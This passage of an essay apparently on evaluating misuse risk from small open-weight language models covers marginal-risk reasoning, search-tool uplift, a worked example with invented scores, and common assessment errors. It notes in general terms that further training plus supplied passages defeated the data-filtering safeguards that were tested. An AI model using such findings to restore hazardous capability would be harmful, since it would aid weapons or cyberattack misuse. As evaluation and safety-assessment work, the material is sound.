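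Some developers argue from marginal risk instead. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, because an existing open model scored about as well on most tests. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a 32-billion-parameter model for programming. Meta found that the model generally did no better than three larger open-weight models, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk.

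Meta's results also show no sign that models with more knowledge were better at hacking. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, its model scored 63.6 per cent, against 69.0 for Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters. Both models solved ten of 40 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest knowledge score, 70.5 per cent, but solved only seven puzzles. With so few puzzles, the ranking could be due to luck.

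Marginal risk is worth measuring, but it has two weaknesses as a basis for deciding whether to release a model. Each new model raises the baseline for the next, so the total risk can grow even though no single release seems to add much. A large open model is also an imperfect substitute for a small one, which people can run privately on a laptop. Most people would have to rent servers to run a model with 480 billion parameters, and the server company might notice what they were doing.

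Names like "Lite" don't indicate how risky a model is. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the model's scores on hazardous knowledge are within the range typical of leading models. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest, as High capability in both biology and cybersecurity (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Neither company gives a parameter count, so these cases don't show that a model with 4 billion parameters could reach the same level.

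### Whether a model adds anything to a search engine

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the search tool without the model, and anyone who thinks that retrieval makes small models dangerous has to answer this objection. Peppin and colleagues report that an American government commission on biotechnology reasoned similarly in January 2024. It concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon because they offered nothing beyond what was on the internet.

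A small model seems to give little uplift whether a fact is easy or hard to find. If the fact is easy to find, the model adds little because the person could find it too. If the fact is hard to find, a model that found it would add a lot, but a small model usually fails to find it.

The usual reply is that finding a page is only part of the work. A novice also has to choose the search terms, decide which of two conflicting sources to believe, understand a paper written for specialists and work out why an attempt failed. A model might do all of this for them. These tasks mostly require reasoning, and developers keep making smaller models that can do it.

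The trial by Zhang and colleagues supports the reply, because novices with language models did much better than those who had only the internet. It's less clear which part of the work the models helped with, since the advantage disappeared on the one task where both groups received the relevant paper.

The reply therefore defeats the general claim that searchable facts mean little uplift, at least for written work with large models, but it is weaker for small ones. None of the published trials described above gave novices a small model, and a novice who can't judge an answer will repeat the model's mistakes. The reply is strongest where people can check the advice themselves. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time is therefore useful in a cyberattack, whereas the same error rate could waste weeks in a laboratory.

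A trial comparing three groups would settle much of this, but it would be expensive: one group would use a search engine, one a small model with search, and one a large model with search. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, recruited 46 technical and 32 operational specialists to judge attack plans by non-experts, and each plan needed four to six ratings. Most assessors of small models will have to estimate uplift from test scores instead.

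### A worked assessment

The scores in this example are invented. An assessor is comparing two open-weight models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 400 billion, and has broken down two hazards into the facts and faults involved. The written part of the knowledge-heavy hazard requires knowing four rare facts and solving one fault. The skill-heavy hazard requires knowing one rare fact and solving four faults. The assessor leaves out common facts because anyone can look them up.

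Both models have room to store the relevant knowledge, because a specialist field of a million facts would take up about 0.25 per cent of the small model's capacity. The assessor therefore tests both models, as well as novices who have only a search engine. To keep the arithmetic simple, the scores are the same for both hazards, and search doesn't help the novices with faults.

| Test (invented scores) | 4-billion model | 400-billion model | Novice with a search engine |
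|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia, from memory | 34% | 66% | Not tested |
| Rare facts in the field, from memory | 10% | 50% | Not tested |
| Rare facts, with the right passage supplied | 85% | 95% | Not tested |
| Rare facts, with search | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Solving faults | 70% | 75% | 40% |

The small model's developer left hazardous text out of its training data. From memory, the model scores 10 per cent on the rare facts, while others of the same size score 20 per cent, so the filter seems to have worked. But with search, they all score 60 per cent. The filter should therefore count as reducing misuse risk only if the model's users have no way of looking things up.

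The assessor estimates the chance of getting every step right by multiplying the scores, which assumes the steps are independent. With search, the small model's chance on the knowledge-heavy hazard is 0.6⁴ × 0.7, or about 9.1 per cent.

| Who does the work (invented scores) | Knowledge-heavy: 4 facts, 1 fault | Skill-heavy: 1 fact, 4 faults |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with a search engine | 1.0% | 1.0% |
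| Small model without tools | Under 0.01% | 2.4% |
| Large model without tools | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Novice does the searching, small model solves the faults | 1.8% | 9.6% |
| Small model with search | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Large model with search | 30.7% | 25.3% |

Without tools, the small model looks harmless for the knowledge-heavy hazard. It does far worse than a novice with a search engine, and the large model is several hundred times as likely to succeed. An assessor who saw only these results would clear the small model for that hazard and worry only about the other hazard.

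Allowing search changes the assessment of the small model's misuse risk. With search, the small model is about nine times as likely as the novice to get the knowledge-heavy work right, and its disadvantage against the large model falls to a factor of about three. On the skill-heavy hazard, its figure is more than half the large model's.

The row in which the novice does the searching tests the argument about uplift. The model supplies no facts in this case and only helps with troubleshooting. That help less than doubles the novice's chance on the knowledge-heavy hazard but multiplies it by more than nine on the skill-heavy one. The importance of the reply to O'Brien and colleagues therefore depends on how much of the work is troubleshooting.

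The result also depends on how scattered the facts are. Suppose the small model with search finds only 30 per cent of them and the large one finds 70 per cent. Their chances on the knowledge-heavy hazard become about 0.6 and 18 per cent, a thirtyfold difference instead of a threefold one. Having to find four facts in a row magnifies any difference in how often the models find each one, so a model's small size can still protect against a hazard that requires a lot of obscure research. It magnifies measurement errors just as much, so the assessor should report a range.

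These figures cover only written work. If one person in ten could manage the physical part of the knowledge-heavy hazard, the chance of success would fall from 9.1 to 0.9 per cent for a novice with the small model, and from 1.0 to 0.1 per cent for a novice without it. Success would be rare, though still nine times as likely with the model. The skill-heavy hazard might have no physical part, in which case the 14.4 per cent would not change. These figures also assume that the novice follows the model's correct answers, which real novices often fail to do.

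Given these numbers, the assessor should treat the small model as a serious concern for the skill-heavy hazard and a smaller but real concern for the knowledge-heavy hazard. If an equally capable small model is already free to download, the assessor should report both the uplift and the low marginal risk, because either one alone would mislead decision-makers.

### How such a judgement goes wrong

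Testing without tools is the easiest mistake to spot, because the only evidence about hazardous knowledge will be answers to closed-book questions, often multiple-choice. In the worked example, this mistake hides nearly all of the small model's risk on the knowledge-heavy hazard. The opposite mistake is to test only with tools. Meta warns that very good tools may mask differences between models, and someone might later use the weaker model without them. The tools also have to suit the model. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) lists a 32,000-token input limit among the Microsoft model's limitations, so a search tool that returned several long papers at once would make the model look less capable than it is.

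A model that refuses hazardous questions can score as if it didn't know the answers. The usual sign is a score near zero on those questions from a model that does well in ordinary science, as happened with the released version of gpt-oss. Li estimates that refusals can lower scores by tens of percentage points. Partial refusals are harder to notice. Meta saw gpt-oss respond to some hacking puzzles with general advice on strategy instead of attempting them, and these responses were scored as failures. Reading a sample of the answers is the only reliable way to find such refusals, because they get the same score as failed attempts.

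Some assessments use trivia scores to judge a model's ability in a specialist field. The smaller gpt-oss model scores 60 per cent lower than the larger one on SimpleQA, a trivia test, but only 11 per cent lower on GPQA-Diamond, a science test (71.5 against 80.1). Someone who had seen only the trivia scores would badly underestimate the smaller model's ability in science. An assessment has this problem if none of its closed-book questions come from the field relevant to the hazard.

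An assessment can easily leave out later specialist training, because including it means testing a model that doesn't exist yet. It has been left out if every score comes from the version the developer plans to release. Meta left it out deliberately, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be expert at developing language models, but plans to include it in future. Wallace and colleagues instead assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of more than a million dollars. They add that hazardous ability could also arise by accident, when someone trains a model for ordinary science. Retraining a small model takes much less memory than retraining gpt-oss, so more people could do it.

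Suppose that extra training raised the small model's memory for rare facts in the worked example from 10 to 40 per cent. Its chance of success on the knowledge-heavy hazard without tools would rise 256-fold, to 1.8 per cent. Thorough filtering can make this kind of training less effective. In *Deep Ignorance*, training on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject did not bring the filtered models up to the level of the unfiltered one. But every safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues tried failed when they combined further training with supplied passages, so an assessor should test the two together as well as separately.

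The last mistake is to treat a verdict as permanent. A published model's parameters don't change, but training methods and search software keep improving, and anyone can use them with the old model. Verdicts about a size class also go out of date as new models come out. Gemma 4 E2B has 2.3 billion parameters, or 5.1 billion including the lookup tables that Google DeepMind counts separately. It roughly matches Gemma 3 27B, which came out in 2025. The newer model is well ahead in competition mathematics (37.5 against 20.8 per cent) and about level in graduate-level science, but behind on the broad subject questions of MMLU-Pro (60.0 against 67.6).

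If the small model in the worked example improved from 70 to 80 per cent at solving faults, its chance of success on the skill-heavy hazard with search would rise from 14.4 to 24.6 per cent, almost the same as the large model's today. An assessment should therefore date each score, and the assessor should repeat the reasoning and search tests every few months, or sooner if a much better model of the same size comes out.
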